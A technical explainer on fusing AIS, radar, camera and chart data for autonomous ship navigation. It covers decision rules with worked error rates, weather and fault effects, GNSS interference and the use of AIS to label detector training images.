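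Small differences between AIS and radar positions are normal. *Image and AIS Data Fusion Technique for Maritime Computer Vision Applications* (2023) lists GPS uncertainty and time differences among the known problems of AIS. Software should therefore project the AIS position forward to the present before comparing it with the radar position.

A vessel's type can affect which ship has to give way. A power-driven ship must usually keep clear of a sailing vessel, so if AIS reports a motor vessel and the camera detects a yacht under sail, it is safer to plan for the yacht.

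When the camera does not detect a charted buoy, radar can help narrow down the cause. If an echo appears at the charted position, the camera is the likely problem. If neither sensor detects the buoy, it may have drifted, or the ship's estimated position may be wrong. A position error is more serious because the software would also be reading charted depths for the wrong place.

### Five rules for combining reports

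Engineers working on sensor networks have studied this problem for decades. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, survey the standard rules, several of which suit a ship:

- **Accept any report.** The system treats an object as real if at least one channel reports it.
- **Require agreement.** Every channel must report the object.
- **Majority vote.** More than half of the channels must report it.
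- **Weight by confidence.** Each report, or missing report, counts according to how reliable the channel is.
- **Weight by conditions.** The weights also change with the light, weather, range and type of object.

Suppose the radar misses 5% of boats and gives a false alarm in 2% of checks on empty water. The camera misses 10% and gives a false alarm in 3%. A check here means one decision about whether a boat is in a given area. If the channels are independent, accepting any report misses a boat only when both channels do:

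0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%

It avoids a false alarm only when both channels correctly report nothing, so the false-alarm rate is

1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 0.049, or 4.9%

If the system requires both channels to agree, it finds a boat only when both detect it, so it misses 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5% of boats. It raises a false alarm only when both channels are wrong at the same time, which happens in 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06% of checks.

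| Rule | Missed boats | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 5% | 2% |
| Camera alone | 10% | 3% |
| Accept any report | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Require agreement | 14.5% | 0.06% |
| Two out of three, with a thermal camera | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Requiring agreement therefore misses more boats than either sensor alone. The last row adds a thermal camera with the same error rates as the visible one and assumes its errors are independent too. That assumption is optimistic for two cameras, and misses that occur together would also raise the 0.5% figure.

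Majority voting works badly if the third channel is AIS. For a boat without a transponder, AIS always counts as a vote against, so the radar and camera must both detect the boat and the miss rate returns to 14.5%. AIS should have no vote on such a boat. Voting also works badly when similar sensors are counted separately. In the simulation by Miao and colleagues, a simple vote among AIS and the three radar bands would go three to one against the ship that the radar cannot detect, even though its AIS report is correct. Their tracker combines probabilities instead of voting.

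### How much one report is worth

Weighting by confidence uses the same error rates to estimate the probability that a boat is there. Suppose 100 of 10,000 checks cover an area with a boat in it. The table shows how often each combination of reports would occur.

| Reports | Checks with a boat | Checks without a boat | Probability of a boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and camera | 85.5 | 5.9 | 94% |
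| Radar only | 9.5 | 192 | 4.7% |
| Camera only | 4.5 | 291 | 1.5% |
| Neither | 0.5 | 9,411 | 0.005% |

Most single-channel reports in this example are false because most of the water is empty. But they also cover 14 of the 100 boats.

*Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) shows that the best rule for combining independent channels is a weighted sum of their decisions, with larger weights for more reliable channels. This is equivalent to multiplying odds, as a tracker does to calculate the probability that a target exists. The weights have to come from measured error rates, not from a neural network's raw confidence scores.

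The correct weight for each channel changes with the conditions, as in the earlier fog example. If a low sun in front of the camera raises the share of boats it misses from 10% to 80%, the probability that a boat is present when only the radar reports one rises from 4.7% to 28%.

### Matching the rule to the action

A 4.7% chance of a boat is too low to say that a boat is there, but it may be high enough to slow down. If C is the cost of a needless action and L is the loss that the action would prevent, the ship should act when

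p > C / (C + L)

where p is the probability that the danger is real. This assumes that the action would prevent the loss and that the boat, if real, is in the ship's way.

Suppose a collision has a penalty of 10,000, a needless slowdown 1, a needless call to an operator 5 and a needless turn 300. The ship should then slow down above a probability of 0.01%, call the operator above 0.05% and turn above 2.9%. In the example above, a camera-only report would justify slowing down and calling the operator, while a radar-only report would also justify a turn. In a busy channel, where a needless turn might have a penalty of 1,000, the threshold for turning rises to 9.1%, and the radar-only report would no longer justify a turn.

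These values are invented, but they show why the system should not use one rule for every action. Tracking an unconfirmed object has almost no downside, so the system should track any reported object. This is also close to what the collision regulations require. Rule 7, reprinted in North of England P&I Association's *Colregs Rule 07 Risk of Collision* (2016), calls for radar plotting or equivalent systematic observation of detected objects. Rule 8 requires a ship to slow down or stop if necessary to allow more time to assess the situation. Slowing down is therefore a proper response while the software is still determining which channel is right.

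A turn needs stronger evidence because it can create a new danger, for example by taking the ship towards shallow water or across another ship's path. In its code for autonomous ships, IMO expects avoiding action to be based on an assessment of the risk and not to create another intolerable risk. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) reports that IMO adopted this as a non-mandatory code in May 2026.

Slowing down has risks too. A ship that brakes hard because its detector reports a wave as a boat could injure standing passengers or surprise a vessel following close behind. If false alarms are frequent, the owner may raise the detection thresholds to keep to the timetable, and the system would then miss more boats.

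With one check a minute, calling the operator on any report would produce about three false alarms an hour in empty water, while requiring agreement would produce one every 28 hours. An operator supervising three ferries would get nearly nine false calls an hour under the first rule and might start to dismiss them without looking. Under IMO's code, designers should minimise the number of alerts, especially high-priority ones, and give operators ample time and enough information to take over. A system could meet both aims by slowing the ship at the first report and calling the operator only if the object persists on a risky course.

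### When a missing echo cancels a camera report

The most dangerous way to require agreement is a radar veto, in which the system discards any camera detection that the radar does not confirm. This removes many false alarms caused by glare and waves, but it also removes boats that the radar misses, which are the ones the ship most needs a camera to detect.

Suppose that in a choppy sea the radar misses 60% of low wooden boats while the camera still misses 10%, and that their misses are independent. If the radar can veto camera detections, the system keeps only the 36% of boats that both channels detect, so its miss rate is 64%, compared with 10% for the camera alone. If the system accepts a report from either channel, its miss rate is 6%.

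Fixed weights can have nearly the same effect. If the software assumes the radar misses 5% of all boats, it gives the wooden boat a probability of 1.5% after a camera-only report. With the correct miss rate of 60%, the probability would be 16%. The weights therefore have to depend on the kind of boat, which the camera's class and size estimates can help determine.

IMO's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for integrated navigation systems (INS)* could encourage a veto if designers applied it too broadly. It covers bridge systems that combine several instruments, and it calls for checks that compare data from at least two independent sources, if available. If a check fails or is impossible, the system should give a warning, and automatic control should not use the unverified data.

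Refusing to use data when sources disagree makes sense for a heading or a position. If two compasses disagree, the autopilot should not follow a possibly wrong one, and the warning lets the crew take over. But refusing to use an obstacle report means steering as if the water were empty. For targets detected by more than one source, IMO asks only that the system be able to match them for "mutual monitoring", so the standard does not clearly require the system to discard a target when sources disagree. A safer reading for an autonomous ship is that the planner keeps an unconfirmed obstacle as a possible hazard and the disagreement triggers a warning.

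### The Plymouth study of false inputs

In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) studied whether comparing channels helps against deliberate deception as well as accidental false alarms. They ran sea trials near Plymouth with *Bauza*, an uncrewed vessel operated by the University of Plymouth, and recorded its camera, radar, AIS and chart displays on several days between 2022 and 2024.

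Their method, Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR), uses a separate neural network to find contacts in the camera image, the radar picture and the AIS display. It then makes three checks on each contact:

1. Does another channel show a matching contact where one should exist?
2. Do the positions agree after conversion to a common view?
3. Do other details fit, such as the ship's length in AIS and the size of its radar echo?

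Each check adds a fixed amount to the network's confidence if the contact passes and subtracts the same amount if it fails. The final score stays between 0 and 1. With adjustments of 0.2, a contact that starts at 0.6 would rise to 1 if it passed all three checks and fall to 0 if it failed them all. Developers choose the adjustments, so the score is not a probability. The system shows the score to a remote operator and does not block any contacts itself.

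Walter and colleagues measured the mean squared error between the score and the correct answer, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. A lower error is better.

| Test | Without DFCR | With DFCR | Reduction | Best other defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% | None tested |
| Small changes spread across the images | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% | 0.195 (JPEG compression) |
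| Misleading patterns in the camera image | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.199 (training on such patterns) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% | None tested |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% | None tested |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% | None tested |

The headline reduction of "up to 100%" for false signals applies to a single false contact. Walter and colleagues argue that more false contacts give the checks more information. That fits the improvement from three false contacts to five, but not the much larger error with three than with one. Several false contacts might sometimes match each other by chance and so pass the checks.

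Ordinary JPEG compression protected against small image changes better than DFCR did, but Walter and colleagues warn that it can also erase small, distant boats. The changes targeted the networks that read the AIS and radar pictures, so false contacts in one could support false contacts in the other. A system that took AIS messages and radar tracks directly as data would avoid this weakness.

The perfect result against misleading camera patterns needs the most caution. Walter and colleagues think much of it came from the lack of matching AIS or radar contacts. The system "effectively disregarded" camera contacts without radar support if they were large enough and within radar range. The size condition is sensible because it limits the penalty to objects the radar should have detected. But a system that gave every unconfirmed camera contact a score of zero would also have scored perfectly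 on this test, and it would have rejected the wooden boat too.

None of the attacks tried to hide a real vessel, so the reductions under attack apply only to false contacts. In the test without attacks, the average error fell but the errors became more spread out. Their range implies that at least one real contact scored 0.23 or less, below the networks' default reporting threshold of 0.3. An operator who trusted the score might have ignored that contact.

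Walter and colleagues also found that coordinated false inputs could deceive a basic fusion system. When false information is consistent across channels, a check for agreement makes it more believable. They strengthened the system with further checks, including the size comparison, but did not report a separate score for coordinated inputs.

### One radar echo under each rule

An autonomous ferry is travelling at 12 knots into a low sun along a busy channel. Its radar picks up an echo 1.8 nautical miles ahead, but there is no AIS message and the camera detector draws no box. The echo comes from a fishing boat approaching at 6 knots, so the two will meet in six minutes. In this light, the camera will first detect the boat at 0.6 nautical miles. The software checks once a minute and uses the error rates and costs from the earlier examples.

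If the ferry treats any report as reason to turn, it turns at once and passes the boat with plenty of room. But it would also turn for a false echo, perhaps towards another ship in the channel.

If the ferry requires the radar and camera to agree, it does nothing for four minutes, until the camera detects the boat with two minutes left. If the camera's network does not recognise this type of boat at all, the ferry never reacts.

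A majority vote among radar, camera and AIS gives the same result. At first, only radar detects the boat, so the vote is two to one against it. Because the boat has no AIS transponder, the result can change only if the camera detects it.

With fixed confidence weights, the first check gives a probability of 4.7%. The ferry slows down and calls the operator but does not turn, because a turn in this channel requires 9.1%. If the second check gives the same reports and its errors are independent of those in the first, the probability rises to 19% and the ferry turns, with five minutes' warning instead of six. A lasting false echo, such as a reflection from the ferry's own mast, would break the independence assumption and could cause a needless turn.

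If the weights allow for the sun, the first check gives a probability of 28% and the ferry can turn immediately. A second check would raise the probability to 94%. The weights can allow for the sun only if the software has data showing that it is affecting the camera.

Slowing down helps under any of these rules. If the ferry slows to 6 knots at the first echo, the two meet after nine minutes instead of six, ignoring the time needed to lose speed. This gives the radar longer to follow the echo and the operator longer to study the image.

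In fog, Rule 19 of the collision regulations, as printed by the US Coast Guard's Navigation Center, requires a ship that detects another by radar alone to take avoiding action in ample time if a close-quarters situation is developing or there is a risk of collision. As far as possible, it should not turn to port for a vessel ahead unless it is overtaking that vessel. A ferry that waited for its camera to confirm the radar echo could break this rule even if its software was working as designed.

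## Conditions and faults that degrade several channels at once

Radar is a good backing channel in fog, which obscures the camera's view but hardly affects radar. But in a steep sea, the waves that hide a low boat from the camera also mask its radar echo. A condition or fault that degrades several channels at once is called a common cause. It can be environmental, such as rain or waves, or come from the target, when a boat is hard for every sensor to detect. It can also be a shared input, such as the satellite position that both AIS and the chart depend on, or a shared installation, such as a single mast or power supply.

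### Fog

Fog droplets scatter light, so the contrast between a hull and its background falls exponentially with distance:

C(R) = C₀ e^(−σR)

where C₀ is the contrast close up, R is the distance and σ measures how thick the fog is. Visibility V is usually defined as the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, which gives σ = 3.912 / V. With a visibility of 1 km, a ship at 200 m keeps 46% of its contrast and a ship at 500 m keeps 14%.

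Fog weakens a ship's radar beam very little, because the wavelengths used, about 3 cm (X-band) and 10 cm (S-band), are more than a thousand times the width of a typical fog droplet. Heavy rain can seriously degrade X-band radar. In their review of restricted visibility, Liu and colleagues write that X-band radar fails in poor visibility, which is wrong when fog is the only cause.

Tests of camera detectors in real fog can be misleading. *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 detectors on images from a supply vessel near Zhoushan. The scores below are average precision in per cent, averaged over a range of box-overlap thresholds.

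| Conditions | Images | Best detector | YOLOX-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14,688 | 71.9 | 67.3 |
| Fog | 3,380 | 72.9 | 69.9 |
| Low light | 578 | 72.9 | 69.8 |
| Glare | 900 | 70.7 | 66.6 |
| Rain | 694 | 65.5 | 60.5 |

All 20 detectors that Liang and colleagues tested scored higher in fog than in normal conditions, although they write that fog degraded every detector. The likely reason is that people can label only the ships they can see. The team also discarded images that were badly blurred or contained no ships. A ship completely hidden by fog therefore counted neither as a target nor as a miss.

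Simulated fog avoids this problem because the labels come from the clear images. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a drone detector's mAP50 fell from 95.6% to 4.8% in the thickest simulated fog. Training on foggy images raised the score in moderate fog from 22.9% to 82.9%. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that recall dropped much more sharply than precision, so the detector mainly missed drones rather than reporting false ones. A drone against the sky is only a rough substitute for a boat in fog, but the radar has to detect the boats that the camera misses.

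### Rain at X-band and S-band

Rain weakens a radar beam on the way out and again on the way back. ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005) gives the loss in decibels per kilometre as

γ = k Rᵅ

where R is here the rain rate in millimetres per hour, and k and α depend on the frequency. (A loss of 3 decibels halves the signal.) For horizontally polarised waves, the formula gives:

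| Rain rate | X-band (9 GHz) | S-band (3 GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm/h | 0.05 dB/km | 0.0008 dB/km |
| 16 mm/h | 0.29 dB/km | 0.004 dB/km |
| 50 mm/h | 1.29 dB/km | 0.017 dB/km |

The first two rates are the ones that IMO calls light and heavy rain. It sets no minimum detection range for either.

Heavy rain leaves 43% of the X-band echo from a 10-metre boat at 3.4 nautical miles, the detection range that IMO sets for X-band in clear conditions (a round-trip loss of 3.6 decibels). In the simplest model, an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the detection range shrinks only to about 2.9 nautical miles. In a downpour of 50 mm an hour, it would shrink to about 2 nautical miles. At S-band, heavy rain removes only about 1% of the echo.

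Reflections from the rain itself are usually the bigger problem. Raindrops are much smaller than the wavelength, so their echo strength varies with the inverse fourth power of the wavelength. X-band radar has a third of the wavelength of S-band, so it receives about 80 times as much reflection from the same volume of rain.

Suppose the 10-metre boat is 5 km away in heavy rain, and the radar's pulse covers 37 m in range. IMO gives the boat a radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects, of 2.5 m² at X-band and 1.4 m² at S-band. By a rough calculation, the rain around the boat would have a cross-section of about 9 m² in a typical X-band beam 1° wide, nearly four times the boat's, and about 0.2 m² in a typical S-band beam 2° wide, a seventh of the boat's. Filters can remove part of the rain echo but may also remove the boat's.

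S-band, however, is worse at detecting small objects. IMO expects a radar in clear conditions to detect a small channel marker at 2 miles on X-band but only 1 mile on S-band. A ship with one radar on each band is therefore better protected than a ship with two radars on the same band.

Rain also affects cameras, and it lowered the score of the best detector in Liang and colleagues' test by 6.4 points. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports larger losses for road detectors trained only on clear days, with one network scoring 29% lower in rain and another 19% lower. Liang and colleagues' detectors may have lost less because their training images included rain.

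Results from automotive radar are weak evidence of how ship radar performs in rain. *WS-DETR* (2025), which combines a camera with the 77 GHz radar of the WaterScenes dataset, scored 3.6 points above the best comparison model in poor light and 2.5 points above it in bad weather. But at 77 GHz, ITU's formula gives a loss of 8.3 decibels per kilometre in heavy rain, nearly 30 times the loss at X-band.

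### Waves and spray

Waves can block the camera and the radar at once, because both look across the water from nearly the same place. Suppose both sensors are 20 m above the sea and a small boat is 2 km away. A wave crest 20 m in front of the boat and 1 m above average sea level hides any part of the boat less than 0.8 m above that level. If the boat is in a trough 1 m deep, the crest hides its lowest 1.8 m, which may be the whole boat. At 500 m, the sensors look down more steeply, and the same crest hides only what is less than 0.2 m above average sea level.

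The camera has one advantage here because it takes many images a second. If the boat is visible for 2 seconds in every 8, a camera taking 10 images a second has about 20 chances to detect it on each wave. A radar beam that passes every 2.5 seconds would hit the boat on only about a quarter of its turns, which is below the 5 scans in 10 at which IMO expects a radar tracker to keep tracking a target. Even when the beam does hit the boat, echoes from nearby waves may mask it.

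The ship's own movement affects radar and cameras differently. IMO requires that roll and pitch of up to 10° not substantially reduce radar detection. A camera can lose detail as the ship rolls, especially in poor light, when it needs longer exposures. The study of drones in simulated fog cites an earlier test by Munir and colleagues, in which heavy motion blur cut the score of the same type of detector from 95.6% to 21.9%.

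Spray mainly affects the cameras. It can cover every forward-facing lens at once, so a second camera beside the first is a poor backup. It can also leave a film of water on the radar's cover and weaken its echoes, but it is less likely to stop the radar from working. Over time, salt can corrode the seals of the camera and radar housings and let water in.

### Which channels remain

The table shows, for each condition, which channels could still detect a boat that has no AIS. AIS and the chart are often unaffected, but neither can show such a boat.

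| Condition | Camera | Radar | AIS and chart | What can still detect the boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Loses distant boats | Almost unaffected | Unaffected | Radar |
| Darkness | Visible-light camera is weak | Unaffected | Unaffected | Radar, thermal camera |
| Low sun | Blinded in one direction | Unaffected | Unaffected | Radar |
| Heavy rain | Blurred, with less contrast | X-band suffers much more than S-band | Largely unaffected | Mainly S-band radar |
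| Steep sea | Waves hide low hulls and cause false alarms | Waves hide hulls and mask echoes | Largely unaffected | Possibly nothing |
| Spray | Forward lenses covered | Slightly weakened | Unaffected | Radar |
| Satellite interference | Relative bearing still works | Relative range and bearing still work | Positions wrong or missing | Camera and radar |
| Failure of a shared power supply | Lost | Lost | Lost | Nothing |

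A storm can bring rain, waves, spray and darkness together. The radar might compensate for the camera in each of these conditions alone but fail when they coincide. Testing fog and waves separately would not reveal this failure.

### A boat that every channel finds difficult

Some boats, such as a wooden boat 5 m long and 1 m high with no AIS transponder, are hard to detect even in good weather. Wood reflects radar weakly, and much of the echo may come from the engine and other metal parts. If the boat reflects a tenth as much as IMO's 10-metre boat, the simple fourth-power model gives an X-band detection range of 1.9 miles instead of 3.4.

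For a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60° view, the boat seen side-on at 1 km is about 9 pixels long and 2 pixels high. Many of the faster detectors that Liang and colleagues tested shrink the image to 640 pixels across before analysing it, which would leave the boat 3 pixels long. Their best detector scored 88.4% on large ships but 56.7% on objects that covered less than 32 × 32 pixels. They labelled every vessel as "ship", so the results do not measure how often the detectors missed small wooden boats.

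The radar and the camera are therefore likely to miss many of the same boats, even when no weather or fault affects both sensors. Labels made from AIS could also leave such boats out of the camera's training data.

Required radar detection ranges have increased much more for large ships than for small boats. IMO's *Performance Standards for Navigational Radar Equipment* (1971) required detection of a 5,000-ton ship at 7 miles and a 10-metre boat at 3 miles. The 2004 ranges given earlier are 4 miles longer for the ship but at most 0.4 miles longer for the boat.

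### Satellite interference near the Strait of Hormuz

AIS and the chart both depend on satellite positioning systems such as GPS, known together as GNSS. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so a receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing sends false signals, so the receiver calculates a wrong position and may give no warning.

The 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran brought large-scale interference. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz targets the navigation systems of up to 1,000 ships a day. Shipping companies have responded by retraining crews in traditional navigation. On 24 September, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which advises merchant ships on security, also described recurring GNSS interference in the Arabian Gulf.

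Suppose spoofing makes an autonomous ferry's receiver place it 500 m too far east, while a nearby coaster still reports its own position correctly. The ferry's software subtracts its own false position from the coaster's AIS position, so the coaster appears 500 m west of its radar echo. Charted buoys also appear 500 m west of their echoes, so AIS and the chart agree on the same wrong offset. In fog, with no camera detection to support the radar, a majority vote would reject the radar two to one.

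If one spoofing transmitter deceives both the ferry and the coaster, their receivers may calculate the same false position, and AIS would then show the two ships in the same place. If satellite signals are jammed, the coaster can still broadcast its name and type, but without a usable satellite position.

Radar range and bearing do not depend on GNSS, because the radar times its own echoes and measures their direction from the ship's bow. Camera bearings do not depend on it either. The ferry can therefore still calculate how close the coaster will pass, but only if its tracker keeps the GNSS error out of the calculation. In a tracker that stores targets by latitude and longitude, every echo would jump by 500 m when the ferry's GNSS position jumps. This is far outside the 122 m gate in the earlier example, so the tracker could lose all its targets at once. Designers can avoid this by tracking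 targets relative to the ship and using a speed log and gyrocompass to allow for its movement.

None of these reports describes an autonomous ship, so this account of the tracker is based on how the software calculates positions, not on a recorded failure.

Ships near Hormuz show other weaknesses of AIS. In the same September advisory, JMIC noted that independent tracking data showed only single-digit numbers of ships crossing the strait in both directions, while US naval data showed about 30 crossings a day. Ships that had switched off AIS may explain part of the gap. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the UK office that relays warnings to merchant ships, lists the flags of 18 ships and marks four as false. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) describes an Iranian tanker with no track record that signalled an unlikely voyage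 past a US blockade.

GNSS interference also occurs outside war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a case from the night of 29 January, when seven ships were approaching the port of Long Beach.

### Heading, time, power and the mast

GNSS interference can also affect heading measurement on vessels that use a satellite compass, which calculates heading from two or more GNSS antennas. If jamming stops the compass, the radar and camera can still measure bearings from the bow, but the software can no longer tell whether its own ship has turned or the target has moved. A gyrocompass finds north without satellite signals, but an error in it shifts the camera and radar bearings together.

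An error in a shared clock can cause a similar problem. If the clock stamps both the camera images and the radar echoes 2 seconds late, the two still match each other, but on a ship turning at 1° a second the software would pair them with a heading that is 2° wrong. As with a gyrocompass error, a comparison with AIS reports or charted buoys could reveal this.

The failure of a shared power supply can disable all the channels at once, and they may take time to restart after power returns. The IMO allows a radar 4 minutes to start from cold, and a ferry at 12 knots travels almost 1.5 km in that time. A separate battery for the radar or one of the cameras would prevent a complete loss.

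Radar and cameras on the same mast share its movements and its blind spots, such as the area behind a funnel or a stack of containers. If the mast twists by 1°, both bearings change by 1°. If it tilts slightly forward, the camera's range estimate can be badly wrong, while the radar's range hardly changes. Radar can therefore reveal a forward tilt but not a twist. Mounting a second camera elsewhere on the ship would help with both twisting and blind spots.

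### Why redundancy can fail

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the faults of cameras, lidar and radar on road vehicles into five categories by their cause:

- hardware faults, such as a cracked lens or a weakened radar receiver
- environmental faults, such as rain or dirt on a lens
- calibration faults, such as a sensor that vibration has turned on its mount
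- software faults inside the sensor, such as late, frozen or missing frames
- synergistic faults, in which several causes combine, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture

They argue that fusion often assumes that sensors degrade independently and give consistent measurements. This works reasonably well when sunlight blinds a camera but the radar still measures range. It can fail for software, calibration and synergistic faults. Software faults corrupt or delay data before fusion begins. Calibration faults shift one sensor's measurements relative to another's while each sensor still appears to work normally. Giving one sensor less weight does not remove the shift. The symptoms of synergistic faults can look like ordinary clutter, so checks designed for single faults may miss them.

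The argument is convincing for faults that several channels share, such as a wrong clock, but weaker for a fault inside one sensor. If a camera freezes, the radar can still detect a boat, but the fusion software may treat the frozen image as current and give the camera's reports too much weight. Calibration faults are more serious because they can cause the software to match a correct camera box to the wrong radar track, as in the earlier example of the small boat in line with a coaster.

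Possenti and colleagues released software with 94 routines that add faults to recorded data, and showed examples on single frames. They did not measure how often redundancy fails or calibrate the severity levels against real damaged sensors. The software processes camera, lidar and radar data separately, so a developer who wants to test a shared clock fault would have to plan matching faults in each.

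The taxonomy also leaves out AIS, charts and GNSS. For ships, Burgess's *Assuring the successful deployment of Maritime Autonomous Systems* lists a taxonomy of sensor degradation as part of a UK testing framework, but does not give its categories.

One design in Possenti and colleagues' review resembles the way ships use radar to back the camera. In it, Jin and colleagues diagnosed faults in a road vehicle's camera and lidar by comparing them with a radar they assumed was fault-free. On a ship, that assumption would be reasonable in fog, but in a steep sea the software could diagnose a camera fault when the camera has correctly detected a boat that the radar missed.

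## Using AIS to label camera training images

A camera detector and an AIS receiver share almost no hardware, but training can still link their errors, which is called training dependence. If developers use AIS reports to label the training images, the network learns mainly from ships that transmit, so it may miss the same boats that are absent from AIS.

### From a radio message to a labelled ship

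The *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors* by BSH, the German maritime agency, describes maritime datasets as rare because collecting the data takes time and money. The person labelling the images has to draw a box around every vessel and often can't tell its length or exact type from the picture, but AIS provides both.

In *Image and AIS Data Fusion Technique for Maritime Computer Vision Applications*, Gülsoylu, Koch and colleagues (2023) developed a way to combine the two sources, using public webcams along the Elbe in Hamburg. The steps are:

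1. The software collects AIS messages from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after each image and estimates where each ship was when the camera took the picture.
2. It converts these positions into points in the image. For this it uses a homography, a formula that maps one flat surface (the water) onto another (the image). The team calculated it from landmarks such as buoys and dock walls.
3. A camera detector draws boxes around the vessels, and the software assigns each AIS position to the nearest box.
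4. The box receives the ship's type, size, speed and heading from AIS.

The team drew boxes by hand in 1,515 images and created 1,658 pairs, each linking a box to an AIS message, in 381 images. In the matching test, the software was right 75% of the time overall, 85% for fixed cameras and 39% for cameras that panned from side to side. The 85% depends heavily on one camera facing a pier with slow-moving tugs. That camera supplied two thirds of the fixed-camera pairs, and the software matched 94% of them correctly, compared with 67% for the other two fixed cameras combined.

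Some errors came from delays in the video stream, which put the AIS position ahead of the ship in the image. Others came from moored vessels that rarely transmitted. The detector drew a box around such a vessel, but the software had no correct message to attach to it.

### The Hamburg pose dataset

*Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* (Holst, Gülsoylu and Frintrop, 2025) extended the method to six-dimensional pose, meaning a vessel's position and orientation in three dimensions. A network trained on such labels could estimate a ship's heading from one image.

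AIS gives the position of the ship's antenna and its distance from the bow, stern and both sides. From these, the software draws the ship's outline on the water. It moves the outline forward to allow for the age of the message, which can be up to 10 seconds, or 62 m of travel at 12 knots. It then projects the outline into the image and compares it with each detected box:

cost = (2Δcentre + Δbottom + Δwidth) / score

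The three differences are fractions of the image size, and the score is the detector's confidence. The software chooses the pairs with the lowest total cost and rejects any pair whose cost is above a limit. It then uses the matched box to correct the outline's position. The top edge of the box gives the ship's height, which AIS does not include.

Holst and colleagues replaced the homography with a full camera model that accounts for landmark height, which reduced the average projection error from about 60 pixels to 12. They labeled the poses of 3,829 vessels in 3,753 of 4,176 images. They had to mark the landmarks by hand, but not the vessels, so a camera left running could add many more labels with little extra work.

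They checked the results by hand for 581 vessels in 500 images:

| Result | Vessels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the correct AIS data | 410 | 70.6% |
| Matched to the wrong AIS data | 24 | 4.1% |
| Unmatched, with no usable AIS data | 141 | 24.3% |
| Unmatched for another reason | 6 | 1.0% |

Missing AIS data also caused 9 of the 24 wrong matches, because the software assigned those vessels another ship's data. The team collected only Class A messages, so some of the unmatched boats may have been transmitting on Class B.

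According to the project's web page, *BONK-pose*, 86% of the labelled vessels had labels comparable in quality to human ones. Of all 581 vessels in the check, labelled or not, only 65% had a label of this quality.

### How an unlabelled boat becomes background

During training, a detector pays a penalty for each difference between its output and the labels. In a simple version, an area with confidence score s costs −ln s if it has a boat label and −ln(1 − s) if it does not. Suppose a share q of similar-looking boats have labels. The average penalty is then

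−q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s)

which is lowest when s = q. The network usually cannot tell from the image whether a boat has a transponder, so it learns one score for all boats that look alike. If 95% of ferries have AIS labels, their score settles near 0.95. If only 20% of small motorboats do, their score settles near 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would then miss nearly all small motorboats, including those that transmit.

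Real detectors use more complicated penalties, and many start from a network trained on images in which people labelled the boats, so the effect could be weaker than calculated here.

Near a marina, AIS can realistically label about 20% of the boats in camera images. Nielsen, Marcolin and colleagues (2026) mounted a camera at Egå Marina in Denmark and labelled 977 boats by hand in 694 images (*Pilot project on the monitoring of small vessel contribution*). About 80% of the boats had no matching AIS data. In separate recordings from a radar at the marina, the share was 90%.

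The share of vessels missing from AIS is much lower in some commercial waters, but it varies by vessel type. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* (2026) estimates that AIS failed to track 16% of all vessels in the bay, but 87% of fishing vessels. A detector trained on AIS labels there would have many labelled examples of cargo ships and very few of fishing boats.

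Wrong AIS positions misplace the labels. Suppose a ferry 300 m away is crossing the view at 12 knots. If software places boxes directly from AIS, a position that is 10 seconds old puts the box about 12° to one side of the ferry. The network then learns from a patch of water labelled "ship" and a ship labelled as background.

The vessel details taken from AIS can also be wrong. IQT's *Maritime Mysteries* shows two vessels that look identical but report different types, one "Tug" and the other "Cargo".

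Other sources of labels create similar links. The Danish tugboat network, for example, learned its boat labels from radar echoes.

### Adding details or deciding which boxes exist

Training depends much less on AIS if AIS only adds details to boxes that people or a separate detector have already drawn. A boat without AIS still has a box, but no name or length. Liu and colleagues describe a similar use in augmented-reality displays, where software shows a ship's AIS identity beside its image. Showing the identity does not change what the camera detector has learned.

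In *Detection and Metric Learning from Pseudo-Labels for Unsupervised Maritime Vessel Identification*, Sangiorgi (2026) separated detecting vessels from identifying them. Three existing detectors proposed boxes, a fourth network checked them, and a tracker followed the vessels from frame to frame. Sangiorgi used AIS only after these steps, to determine which images showed the same ship.

Labeling images with existing detectors avoids direct dependence on AIS, but a new detector trained on those labels can miss the same boats. On a public set of thermal images, the combined detectors found only 75% of the boats, no more than the best of them found alone. If the missed boats were mostly small, many may also have lacked AIS.

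Using AIS to decide which boxes exist is worse. *Automatic Fusion of Satellite Imagery and AIS data for Vessel Detection* describes a system that used AIS, with no hand labels, to label satellite radar images for both training and testing. It reached 88% accuracy, but that figure measures agreement with the AIS-derived labels.

The pose dataset combines both approaches by keeping only the camera detector's boxes that have an AIS match. This is reasonable for pose, because the software needs the ship's dimensions and heading from AIS, but training a detector this way would count unmatched vessels as background. The simple fix is to keep their boxes without a pose. The camera detector had already found 139 of the 141 unmatched vessels with no usable AIS data.

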